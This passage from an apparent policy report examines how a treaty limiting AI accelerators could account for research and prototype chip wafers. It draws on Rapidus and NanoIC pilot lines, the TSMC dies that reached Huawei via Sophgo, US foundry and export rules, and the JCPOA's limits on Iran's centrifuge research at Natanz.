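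Some wafers never followed a complete route. In what Liao and colleagues call a loop test, engineers put several regular lots on hold while they ran a separate set of wafers through a short sequence of steps. A wafer account would show a few new starts that never became finished wafers and an unexplained pause in other lots, so the operator would have to record which test had caused which pause.

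The line had only one mask for each printing step, so it could not print the same layer on two lots at once. That would hardly limit a state that wanted to make accelerators. If each lot took 93 minutes, as full production lots did in Rastogi's simulation of D2, one mask could still serve 15 lots a day.

Ramamurthi and colleagues simulated a much smaller operation that started 128 to 154 lots a year and ran one shift on weekdays. A lot needed 83 hours of processing but was given 10 to 25 times as long to finish, or about five to twelve weeks, depending on its priority and how strict the deadline was. This range is so wide that a slow lot would not stand out.

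The test patterns on research wafers can be lengths of wire, small blocks of memory, or single transistors with contacts for probe needles. NanoIC works on transistors, memory and wiring separately, so many of its wafers would probably be useless as processors even if every structure on them worked.

Rapidus processes wafers one at a time throughout fabrication, whereas other fabs load many together into some machines, and it collects data on each wafer. The company does this to find faults sooner, but the data could also show an inspector where an individual wafer had been.

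### Signs that a line can make accelerators

A line can have the right machines and still be unable to make a working processor. The most basic sign that it can make one is a complete route, from the transistors on the silicon to the top layer of metal wiring.

Rapidus announced working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025. It had printed circuitry on wafers, but Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025) notes that its president did not disclose how many chips worked. In November 2026, UDN's *2奈米技術傳卡關 Rapidus量產恐延後 日本降低對台依賴遇阻* relayed a Bloomberg report that Rapidus had still not made working cells of SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. According to the report, that milestone had been due in the summer, and engineers were also struggling with dust in the cleanroom. The report relies on unnamed people, and Rapidus declined to discuss technical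 details.

SRAM is a demanding test because a processor contains so much of it. The H100's 50-megabyte cache alone needs about 420 million cells, usually with six transistors each. If one cell in a million failed, the cache would have about 420 faulty cells. Designers add spare cells to replace some of them, but a process that can't make SRAM reliably can't make a useful accelerator. Shilov (2026) writes in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that turning functioning transistors into memory cells appears to be considerably harder than making the transistors.

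In its public documents, NanoIC does not claim a complete route for making a processor. imec's *NanoIC pilot line* describes prototypes in which researchers add new components on top of wafers from commercial foundries, or within their wiring layers. The foundry would make the transistors and the Leuven line would do part of the remaining work. Together, the two sites could have the complete route that the research line lacks. A treaty would have to keep such a wafer in the account when it moved between them, since staff at the research line might otherwise record a half-finished processor as an ordinary blank wafer.

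A released design kit is limited evidence that a pilot line can make the chips designed with it. A process design kit contains the rules and models that engineers need to design a chip for a particular process. NanoIC released its first 2-nanometre kit in June 2025 and later added one for 1.4 nanometres, both "pathfinding" kits. SEMI's *NanoIC Pilot Line* (2025), an interview with an imec manager and a professor who works with the institute, explains that such kits use predictions about future processes. Designers can simulate a chip with them but can't order it. Silicon Semiconductor's *NanoIC extends its PDK portfolio* describes prototypes on the line as only an eventual possibility for one of NanoIC's memory kits.

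Evertiq's *FAMES pilot line launches open access call for EU chip industry* (2025) describes another European research line, coordinated by the French institute CEA-Leti, that offers both pathfinding kits and kits whose users can get silicon through shuttles. If NanoIC offered the second kind, outside designs would start to reach its wafers, and inspectors should then ask for the shuttle records described earlier.

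Rapidus's kit is for the process on its own line, and early customers appear to have received it in the first quarter of 2026. That was months before the missed SRAM milestone, so customers could begin designing chips that Rapidus could not yet make. A kit's release is therefore a warning that production may follow, but it doesn't show that the line is ready.

Yield is better evidence, but Rapidus has published no figure. In April 2025, DIGITIMES reported that experts would regard 10 percent on early prototypes as a significant achievement. The company's initial target was 50 percent, with a long-term goal of 80 to 90. A treaty could not use such percentages without specifying the size of the die. If they applied to chips of 100 mm², the yield model used earlier would give these results for a 25-wafer lot of H100-sized dies:

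| Yield of 100 mm² chips | Working H100-sized dies per lot |
|---|---|
| 10% | practically none |
| 50% | about 6 |
| 80% | about 260 |
| 90% | about 670 |

Rapidus could thus reach its initial target and still be unable to make large accelerators economically.

The yield also has to be stable, meaning that successive lots on the same route give similar results. Operators would probably refuse to disclose yield figures, but an inspector could see from the software how often engineers changed the route. A month without changes and with more full lots would suggest that development was ending, but would not prove it, because research lines also keep some routes fixed. According to Tyndall National Institute's *NanoIC Pilot Line*, equipment suppliers can test their machines against the line's baselines, which are standard routes for comparing experiments.

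Customer designs make a line more relevant to an AI treaty even before they lead to large orders. Tenstorrent, a Canadian company that designs AI processors, agreed in 2023 to help develop an accelerator that would be made on Rapidus's 2-nanometre process and used outside data centres. Rapidus was in talks with more than 60 companies in February 2026, but none had signed a volume agreement by mid-year. Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) reported 17 new partners in October, among them Synopsys, which makes software that customers use to design chips. An investor quoted in the article did not consider this evidence of commercial success.

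NanoIC has many outside users, most of whom want to test a machine, a material or a design idea. *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC* quotes imec's chief executive saying that its researchers work "side by side" with chipmakers, suppliers, start-ups and universities. An inspector would therefore have more independent witnesses at NanoIC than at Rapidus's line, at least for work that the partners share.

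Both operators have some access to packaging. Rapidus's prototype packaging line entered full operation in April 2026, according to TrendForce, but the company would still need a supplier of high-bandwidth memory. NanoIC's programme includes bonding dies directly to wafers and building fine wiring between dies.

Research packaging may be a greater near-term concern than research wafers. A line that can't make a processor might still package dies diverted from a commercial fab. By the earlier estimate, 700 H100 dies would need 24 packaging wafers, roughly one lot. Neither operator has published its packaging capacity, and NanoIC's methods may not suit the H100. Even so, a treaty that tracked memory stacks and packaging jobs should include research lines, because a laboratory might be able to package a few hundred accelerators, which would be a small job for a commercial plant.

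### Defining research by purpose or by capability

A treaty could define a research line by its operator's declared purpose or by its technical capability. Under the capability definition, a line would count as production once it can make accelerators, whatever the operator intends. Each definition has at least two plausible versions, which give different answers for the imec and Rapidus lines.

| Test for a production line | NanoIC in late 2026 | Rapidus in late 2026 | When Rapidus becomes production |
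|---|---|---|---|
| It mainly makes chips for sale | Research | Research | Planned for October 2027 to March 2028 |
| Its operator built it in order to sell chips later | Research | Production | September 2023, when construction began |
| It has the machines for a complete advanced process | Probably production | Probably production | Probably mid-2025, when Rapidus had connected its machines |
| It has repeatedly made large working processors | Research | Research | No reliable date, but after SRAM works |

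The two purpose tests differ by at least four years for Rapidus. Its managers have always been open about their intention to sell chips, but the line has so far made only prototypes. If a treaty used the term "research purposes" without further detail, Japan and an inspector could reasonably disagree about whether the line qualified.

A test based on sales has a more serious weakness when the state itself wants the accelerators, because a government could take prototypes for its own laboratory without buying them. Rapidus illustrates the risk because the Japanese state is already its largest shareholder and owns its machines, although nothing suggests that Japan plans to do this. A better purpose test would count chips that anyone uses for computing, even if they are never sold.

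The machine-based test is easier to check and harder to postpone. Inspectors can count scanners, and an operator can't remove one before a visit without leaving traces. But the test would treat NanoIC like a commercial fab even though much of its work can't produce a processor. It would be too broad if it triggered a ban or a tight cap, but it would be a reasonable basis for requiring declarations, since a research scanner can later print products. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) reports that Intel's high-NA scanner at D1X printed products about two years after installation.

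A test based on results comes closest to what matters for a treaty, but the operator has the evidence and may want to keep it secret. To limit disclosure, the operator could declare when a lot first produced a working SRAM block above an agreed size, and later when a large processor first worked, without revealing the yield. A dishonest operator could delay both reports. Inspectors would then have to look for indirect evidence, such as unchanged routes, accelerator mask sets, or wafers going to a packaging line.

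The choice between sales and results would matter most before commercial production. On Rapidus's original schedule, SRAM was due to work in the summer of 2026, more than a year before the first production wafers. If the pilot line then started 128 full lots a year, the lower rate in the simulation by Ramamurthi and colleagues, it would yield about 3,500 working H100-sized dies a year at 0.5 defects per square centimetre, or 90,000 at 0.1. Rapidus would be unlikely to reach the lower defect density so early, and nobody outside the company knows how many lots it runs. Still, a treaty based on sales would classify all these wafers as research.

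The most practical arrangement would use the machine test to decide which lines report, and the results test to decide when inspectors start checking full-route lots individually. NanoIC and Rapidus would declare their wafers now. Inspectors would start checking Rapidus's lots individually once it had a working SRAM block, and NanoIC's only if NanoIC developed a complete route or began making outside processor designs.

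These checks should apply to each process rather than to the whole building. Rapidus plans to begin developing a 1.4-nanometre process in 2026, while its 2-nanometre process is still unfinished, and to start building a separate fab for the 1.4-nanometre process in 2027. If early 1.4-nanometre experiments run in the existing building, the same machines could handle both product wafers and wafers from a process still years from yielding a working chip.

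## Huawei's dies at TSMC and the US rules on chip fabs

In the best-known diversion of AI dies from an advanced fab, TSMC made dies to fill production orders from a Chinese chip designer, reportedly Sophgo, and they turned up in accelerators sold by Huawei. No research label was involved, so the case is about whether a foundry knows its customer, which is a different problem from telling research and production apart. It also led the US government to write a rule for foundries that covers prototypes as well as products.

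### How the dies reached Huawei

The United States placed Huawei on a trade restriction list in 2019, and TSMC says it stopped supplying the company in September 2020. Four years later TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to analyse them, opened an Ascend 910B, Huawei's most advanced AI accelerator at the time. The Japan Times (2024) reported that one of several chips inside came from TSMC. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department in early October 2024. TSMC publicly confirmed on 23 October that it had done so, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

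A second clue appears in Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*, which says that TSMC received a suspicious order for a chip resembling Huawei's processor and reported it promptly. Both accounts may be true, and in both someone recognised a design that was already known.

In April 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) relayed a Reuters report that the chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B. According to TechSpot, Huawei allegedly gave the design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024. Sophgo has denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. Huawei has said that TSMC made no chips for it after the 2020 restrictions took effect, which could be literally true if another company placed the orders.

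John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote in August 2026 that Huawei had obtained "millions" of dies through Sophgo, which he called a front company. Two estimates from early 2025 are more precise. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported that officials had spoken of more than two million dies. Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND put the number at almost three million.

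If a lot of 25 wafers yielded 1,000 usable dies, two million dies would take 2,000 lots, or 50,000 wafers. The imaginary fab in the first section runs 40 engineering lots a month, so it would need more than four years to produce that many dies from those lots alone.

Unnamed sources told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine would imply orders worth at least $500 million. For 50,000 wafers, that would be $10,000 each, a plausible price for a 7-nanometre process. The Commerce Department added Sophgo to its Entity List, the trade restriction list that includes Huawei, in January 2025. The investigation of TSMC does not appear to have led to a public penalty, settlement or finding by late 2026.

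### A balanced account with the wrong customer

If TSMC had kept a treaty wafer account, these orders would probably have passed every comparison an inspector could make at the fab. Each order specified a number of wafers, had a matching mask set, and came from a customer that accepted delivery and paid. Such comparisons can reveal that a fab has removed wafers from an order, but as far as anyone has reported, TSMC delivered exactly what the customer had asked for.

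An inspector would have needed to know whether the design was an AI chip and who the end user would be. The MIRI draft follows AI chips beyond the fab, so under it the diversion should have become apparent within months, when the dies failed to arrive at a monitored packaging plant. TSMC's packaging records could not have helped much, because Moolenaar's letter indicates that the dies left the company unpackaged.

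### Why a small order is harder to check

TechInsights could examine an Ascend 910B because Huawei sold it. A government laboratory that obtained a few hundred accelerators for its own use would have no reason to sell any, so nobody outside could take one apart. TSMC's other clue would also be weaker, since a new prototype may not resemble any processor the foundry's engineers have seen.

The foundry also usually knows less about a prototype customer. The customer may be a start-up with no earlier orders, and it can honestly say that it hasn't decided how to use the chip or whom to sell it to. If the customer books through an intermediary, the foundry may not know its name.

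The foundry has little financial reason to investigate. The largest fine for one 25-wafer lot priced at $440,000 would be $880,000, twice the value of the transaction and far less than what TSMC faced over Sophgo. The foundry could lose much more by turning away an honest customer, since a later order for 1,000 wafers at the same price per wafer would be worth about $17.6 million.

A prototype order gives a fab an early chance to catch a customer that is secretly ordering for someone else. Before a fab makes a design by the million, it normally makes trial wafers to show that the design works. If TSMC had established the final user when it made the first Sophgo wafers, it could have stopped the project after making very few of the dies. This is a good reason to make fabs declare prototypes, even when the prototypes provide very little computing capacity.

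### Three rules with different triggers

Three US rules already affect experimental wafers. They regulate trade and subsidies and do not require a fab to account for its wafers, but their definitions show how rule writers have dealt with research and prototypes.

| Rule | Main trigger | Prototypes and research lines | Quantity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry rule of January 2025 | A foundry or packaging company ships an advanced chip | No exemption; reports for some designers | None |
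| 15 CFR 744.23, on advanced fabs | A supplier sends items to an advanced fab in China or certain other countries | No exemption in a building with advanced production | None |
| 15 CFR part 231, under the CHIPS Act | A subsidised company expands a fab in a country of concern | No separate category | 5 percent growth in capacity |

### The presumption in the foundry rule

Before 2025, US guidance told foundries to be suspicious of a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this failed. Some chips with fewer transistors still exceeded the performance limits in the export rules. A customer could also order a die just below the threshold and have another company combine it with others in one package. Contracts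 sometimes prevented the foundry from analysing the design file, and a chip's performance was hard to work out even from the file.

The bureau, which runs US export controls, therefore chose properties that a foundry can verify. The new rule covers logic chips made on a process of 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced processes. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, re-export it or transfer it within a country, the bureau presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip. The company must then follow the licensing rules for those chips unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

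- The designer is "approved", meaning that the US government has vetted it, or "authorised", meaning that it meets conditions on location and reporting.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on an approved list does the packaging and gives the same attestation.

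The limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The initial lists contained 24 packaging companies and 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Intel.

The foundry can multiply each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then add the results for all the dies in a package, so it does not have to count the transistors. At an illustrative density of 100 million per square millimetre, a 25 mm² die from a shuttle counts as 2.5 billion transistors, and a package reaches the limit at twelve such dies.

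This method closes the gap that the bureau found in the old guidance, but the limit applies per package, not per customer. Eleven of the small dies together have about a third of the area of an H100 die. A customer could order any number of packages of eleven without any of them reaching 30 billion transistors, and 48 would be enough, by area alone, to exceed the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

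### What the rule means for prototypes

The three routes apply equally to samples and products. One prototype above the transistor limit is subject to the same presumption as a shipment of 10,000 finished accelerators.

The presumption is harder to overcome for bare dies, which many shuttle customers receive. The second and third routes both require packaging by a company that can vouch for the result, so neither is available. The designer therefore has to be approved or authorised, even if the die is far too small to be a data-centre processor.

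An authorised designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that the bureau considers lower-risk. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in China or another arms-embargoed country. The designer must also give the foundry information to pass on to the bureau. Sophgo, as a Chinese company, could not have qualified. The location requirement would probably have been more useful against Sophgo than the rule's customer questionnaire, which covers warning signs such as a freight company listed as the final destination. Sophgo designed its own chips and could have answered many of those questions convincingly. A front company in Taiwan with a concealed owner might still pass both tests.

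Foundries report to the bureau every quarter on the controlled chips they make for authorised designers. Each report names the designer, includes the completed questionnaire, and lists the products and the quantity sold. A start-up's prototype accelerators would therefore appear in a government record, but Nvidia's would not, because foundries don't have to report on approved designers. The reports also omit wafer starts and scrap, so they could not show whether a fab had printed more dies than it sold.

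The bureau writes that the changes mainly concern a foundry that exports a chip to a designer or a packaging company. Most engineering lots fall outside the rule because they never leave the fab. A delivery from a fab in Oregon to a customer in Texas is not an export either. An AI treaty would have to cover both cases, since a state that wanted hidden accelerators could take them from a fab on its own territory.

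The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to seek approval from 13 April 2026 to 31 December. After that date, a designer counts as authorised for only 180 days from its application. The 7-nanometre shuttle described earlier was estimated to ship 181 days after its purchase-order deadline. On a similar schedule in 2027, a start-up that applied on the day it ordered could lose its status one day before its dies were due to ship if the bureau had not yet decided.

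### Doubts about enforcement and the revision of November 2026

For 18 months it was unclear how much of the foundry rule still applied. Its presumption determined how a foundry had to classify a chip, but the duty to get a licence for every destination came from the AI Diffusion Rule, another regulation of January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes this as a decision not to enforce the foundry rule itself. The journalist Alexandra Alper reports more accurately that the announcement concerned a regulation the foundry rule referred to, and that this created the uncertainty.

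According to Moolenaar's letter, foundries could not be sure whether they still had to carry out the new checks before sending unpackaged advanced dies to an unapproved designer outside China. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) states that the loophole "remains open today", but also notes testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, that supplying a Chinese front company would be illegal. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a "rule". The law firm Pillsbury considered the AI Diffusion Rule still legally in effect at that time. A treaty clause on experimental wafers could become similarly uncertain if it relied on an obligation in another article that the parties had stopped applying.

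The Bureau of Industry and Security resolved most of this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept and tightened the foundry presumption. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a new licence requirement in section 744.23 for controlled advanced chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorised, wherever the chips are going.

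The revision also closed the two attestation routes to designers from certain countries. These include China, other countries that already faced licence requirements, and Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The closure applies to a company if it or its ultimate parent is based in one of them. A Malaysian start-up with a small 7-nanometre chip can therefore no longer rely on a packaging company's transistor count, and has to seek approval or have its foundry apply for a licence.

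Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers of advanced chips also cannot qualify as authorised, and expects immediate disruption for those not yet approved. The revised rule would have been a much greater obstacle to Sophgo's orders, but it also makes honest start-ups in these countries wait for a government decision before they can receive a first sample.

### "Development" and "production" at advanced fabs

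Section 744.23 also contains older controls on what suppliers may send to fabs. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced them in October 2022 and revised them in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Under paragraph (a)(2), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that an item covered by US rules will help to develop or produce chips at a facility that makes advanced chips in China or another arms-embargoed country. The item can be a scanner, a chemical or a spare part. Advanced logic chips are again those at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, and separate limits apply to memory.

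The US export regulations distinguish "development" from "production". "Development" covers all stages before serial production, including "assembly and testing of prototypes" and "pilot production schemes". "Production" covers all production stages, such as product engineering, manufacture, assembly and testing. Most engineering lots and pilot lines would be development under these definitions, and risk production would be close to the line between the two. The regulations do not set a number of wafers at which production becomes "serial".

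The licence requirement also covers experiments at a facility that makes advanced chips. If a Chinese fab produces 7-nanometre processors and runs engineering lots for a 28-nanometre process in the same building, a supplier needs a licence for items used in either. The rule does not cap the number of experimental wafers or require regular reports on them. The bureau learns about a fab's experiments only through licence applications and its own investigations.

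The rules are less clear for a building used only for development. Paragraph (a)(2) depends on whether the site produces advanced chips, so a supplier could argue that it doesn't cover a separate pilot line that makes only prototypes. An official could answer that making a working 5-nanometre processor is manufacture, and that manufacture is production. Even if the supplier were right, other export controls might still require a licence, for instance because of the machine or the buyer. A treaty that borrowed these definitions would raise the same dispute over any line that, like Rapidus's, makes prototypes long before it sells anything.

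The bureau's guidance has generally treated a facility as the building where production takes place, rather than the whole site or company. This test is easy to apply to an isolated fab but harder to apply to adjoining buildings, because staff can carry wafers between them during fabrication.

Paragraph (a)(3) of the same section is more relevant to the Sophgo case. It requires a licence for AI hardware exported "for an entity" that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to Holland & Knight, the bureau stated in November 2026 that this had always covered indirect purchases by such companies. A foundry that knowingly shipped dies for Huawei to an intermediary in a third country would therefore need a licence, however few dies it shipped. As with Sophgo, it is difficult to find out who the real purchaser is.

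### The capacity limit in the CHIPS Act rules

Part 231 applies to companies that accept subsidies under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that funds new fabs in the United States. For ten years after an award, a recipient may not materially expand its chipmaking capacity in China or another country of concern. The Commerce Department measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts. An expansion of an existing fab is material if the company adds a cleanroom, a production line or other physical space that raises the fab's capacity by more than 5 percent.

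An existing facility is one described in the company's agreement with the department, which also states the facility's capacity at the time. A treaty could use a similar baseline, because inspectors would then have a declared capacity for each line before any dispute began.

The exceptions to the limit concern older, "legacy" chips and do not mention research lines or prototypes. A new pilot line would therefore seem to count toward the 5 percent limit, just as a new production line would. But because the limit depends on added space, a company could convert an existing research line to production and make many more saleable chips without triggering it, as long as the building and its equipment stayed the same. Recipients must notify the department before a planned expansion, but they don't have to report individual lots.

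A separate restriction bars recipients from knowingly carrying out joint research with certain foreign entities on technology that raises national security concerns. The department looks at the partner and the technology in these cases, regardless of the number of wafers.

Part 231 still appears to be in force. The export rules of January 2025 and November 2026 did not amend it, and each recipient has accepted its limits in a contract. The department signed large agreements with TSMC and Intel in November 2024, so the limits on those two companies should run until 2034.

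A 5 percent margin is small for an industrial policy but would be very large for an AI treaty. The imaginary fab starts 240,000 wafers a year, so the margin would let it add 12,000, as many as its engineering lots already use. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, those extra wafers could yield about 336,000 working dies the size of the H100's.

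## Iran's research centrifuges at Natanz

None of the three US rules exempts research as such, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was more lenient. Iran could produce enriched uranium only with its oldest type of centrifuge, but it could test several newer types as long as the tests left no enriched uranium behind. The equivalent for chips would be to let a fab run experimental wafers on condition that no working dies survive.

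### What Iran could test

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope needed for reactors and bombs. A centrifuge spins uranium gas and separates it into a product stream with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. One machine does very little enrichment, so plants connect many in a cascade. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to a few percent, while a bomb needs about 90 percent.

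The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran's deal with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and Britain, took effect in January 2016. Its *Annex I* limited Iran to 5,060 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges for producing enriched uranium at Natanz for ten years. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Iran could test centrifuges with uranium only in the Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant, a smaller facility on the same site. The table shows what Iran could test there during the first ten years.

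| Centrifuge type | Tests with uranium |
|---|---|
| IR-4 | One single machine, and one cascade of up to 10 |
| IR-5 | One single machine |
| IR-6 and IR-8 | Single machines, then small and intermediate cascades, with up to 30 machines from mid-2024 |
| IR-2m, IR-6s and IR-7 | None |

Iran could also operate up to two single centrifuges of each type without uranium, at the pilot plant or at a research centre in Tehran. It could model new types on computers without restriction, but needed approval from a commission of the deal's parties before testing a prototype.

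The plant's equipment had to match these limits. Before the deal, Iran was testing two 164-machine cascades there, one of IR-2m centrifuges and one of IR-4s. It had to move both into monitored storage in the main plant at Natanz. Two of the pilot plant's six research lines kept their pipework for small cascades, and Iran had to modify two others to match. It removed the pipes from another line and left the space empty. On the remaining line, Iran removed the rotors and injected epoxy resin into the pipes.

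### Enriching uranium without keeping any

Iran met the ban on accumulation by mixing the enriched and depleted streams back together. Suppose a test cascade separates 100 grams of uranium containing 0.7 percent uranium-235 into 10 grams of product at 2.5 percent and 90 grams of tails at 0.5 percent. The product contains 0.25 grams of uranium-235 and the tails contain 0.45 grams, so mixing them gives 100 grams at 0.7 percent again. Engineers can measure both streams before mixing them to learn how well the machines work, but the plant keeps no enriched uranium.

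Iran had to recombine the enriched and depleted uranium streams from the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades in welded pipes that prevented withdrawal of either one, and IAEA inspectors verified the arrangement. Iran would have had to rebuild the pipework to keep the enriched uranium. Inspectors could therefore check the rule by looking at the pipes, without judging whether an experiment had a genuine research purpose.

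Other parts of the deal made it harder to run the same tests in secret. Inspectors could visit all parts of the pilot plant daily, and Iran could not do enrichment research with uranium anywhere else. Iran also had to declare the machines that made rotor tubes and bellows, the main moving parts of a centrifuge. The IAEA could count and number all of these parts for 20 years, so a secret research site would have needed rotors that were not in that inventory. An AI treaty could track high-bandwidth memory in a similar way.

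### From tests to 60 percent

After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran abandoned the deal's limits in stages. An IAEA report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019) describes the first days after Iran dropped the research limits. On 7 September 2019, inspectors found 22 IR-4 and 30 IR-6 centrifuges at the pilot plant, some still being installed, along with four machines of other types. The next day, Iran wrote that it would change the pipe connections on four research lines to collect product and tails separately, and inspectors confirmed that it had already changed two of them.

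By 25 September, all three cascades on those two lines, with 50 machines in total, were accumulating enriched uranium or ready to do so, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). Iran had also begun to reinstall IR-4 and IR-2m centrifuges for two 164-machine cascades, the same size as those it had removed under the deal. It planned a third, of IR-6 machines, for the line it had left empty.

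In April 2021, an explosion damaged equipment at the main Natanz plant. Iran responded by moving to 60 percent enrichment, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA confirms Iran has started enriching uranium to 60% purity*. Two cascades on the research lines, one of IR-4 and one of IR-6 machines, were already making uranium enriched to up to 5 percent. Iran told the IAEA on 13 April that it would use them to reach 60 percent. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records that inspectors confirmed four days later that it had started. Iran then declared an enrichment level of 55.3 percent. Samples that inspectors took on 22 April showed enrichment of up to 63 percent, Murphy (2021) of Reuters reported.

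### Why research was not a hiding place

Inspectors followed the change closely, sometimes within hours. Iran announced the main steps in advance, so the case doesn't show how quickly inspectors would have discovered a secret one. But they did notice changes beyond those announced. On 14 April 2021, they saw Iran preparing to produce uranium enriched to 60 percent in the IR-6 cascade alone, but on 17 April they found it was using two cascades. By 21 April Iran had gone back to using one, Murphy reported. In September 2019, inspectors had also noticed that Iran was making rotor tubes from carbon fibre outside their monitoring.

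The research allowance specified which types of centrifuge Iran could run, how many and where, and it set a physical condition that inspectors could check. It was therefore not a loophole through which Iran secretly produced uranium. A duty to declare experimental wafers could include similar limits and a condition to check, whereas an exemption would include neither.

### How research shortened the route to production

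Iran's research helped production despite close monitoring. Iran had been allowed to test the IR-4 and IR-6 centrifuges with uranium, and 19 months after it ended the research limits, it used both to enrich to 60 percent. That April, the IAEA reported that Iran also planned four more IR-4 cascades for the main plant. By early 2025, two IR-6 cascades at Fordow, Iran's other enrichment site, were making 31.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium a month, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025). The pilot plant made 3.3 kilograms a month.

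It is unclear how much of this progress came from the allowance. Iran had run 164 IR-4 machines together before the deal, so it already had experience with cascades larger than the allowance permitted. Under the deal, Iran had also stored its old cascades at Natanz rather than destroying them, so the machines were still available. Still, the tests kept engineers working on the IR-6, and the pilot plant gave Iran a building, a staff and research lines that it could refit.

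The negotiators accepted that research would eventually lead to production. From the end of the eighth year, Iran could have made up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, at first without rotors. The limits on centrifuge types and numbers allowed Iran to keep learning from its research but delayed its use of the results.

Engineers at a fab could likewise destroy every die and keep the measurements, which are often the reason for running the lot. A year of such experiments could lower the defect density enough for each later lot to yield many times more working accelerators. A state could obey a no-accumulation rule throughout that year, then leave the treaty and begin production with a much better process. To prevent this, negotiators would have to restrict the experiments themselves, which would disrupt ordinary chipmaking much more than a no-accumulation rule.

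### The plant and the deal in late 2026

Israel attacked Natanz on 13 June 2025. The IAEA said the above-ground part of the pilot plant was "functionally destroyed" and the underground halls suffered serious damage. Inspectors have not returned to Natanz. Another war began in February 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes the 2015 deal as defunct. The deal's ten-year research limits would have expired in January 2026 anyway.

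The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still could not locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Before the attacks, its inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's account of the agency's report, points out that the failure to locate the uranium does not prove it was diverted.

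Stored material is safe only to the extent that inspectors have access to it. The uranium from the recombined tests would have posed no comparable problem, because it was no more enriched than when it entered the machines. For an AI treaty, this is a reason to destroy working research dies rather than lock them up at the fab. Sealed storage is better suited to fragments and unusable dies.

### Exemptions for small quantities

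Most states have never negotiated a special research allowance. Their standard safeguards agreements follow a model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 36 allows exemptions from safeguards for certain uses, such as gram quantities in instrument sensors. Paragraph 37 allows them for any use, up to national limits of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, ten tonnes of natural and slightly depleted uranium combined, and 20 tonnes each of more strongly depleted uranium and thorium.

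The one-kilogram limit is weighted by how useful the uranium would be for a weapon. If *m* is its mass and *x* its enrichment as a fraction, the amount that counts is

*mx* at 20 percent enrichment or more, and 5*mx*² below that

Because the exemption limit weights uranium by enrichment, a state could exempt about 1.7 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, or 148 kilograms enriched to 3.67 percent. A treaty could similarly weight experimental chips by computing capacity.

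These exemptions are narrower than an exemption for experimental wafers would be. The state has to request them, so the IAEA knows the material exists, and the limits apply to the total amount exempt at any one time. Under paragraph 38, safeguards apply again if someone processes or stores exempt material together with safeguarded material. A chip treaty could likewise count a prototype accelerator as soon as its owner connected it to a declared cluster.

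Under paragraph 11 of the model agreement, safeguards end when the IAEA determines that material has been used up or is practically irrecoverable, so an operator can't remove scrap from the account by calling it waste. Paragraph 65 lets operators combine small amounts, such as laboratory samples, into one report. A similar rule for wafers would let engineers who break them to examine under a microscope report a month's fragments together.

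### South Korea's unreported experiments

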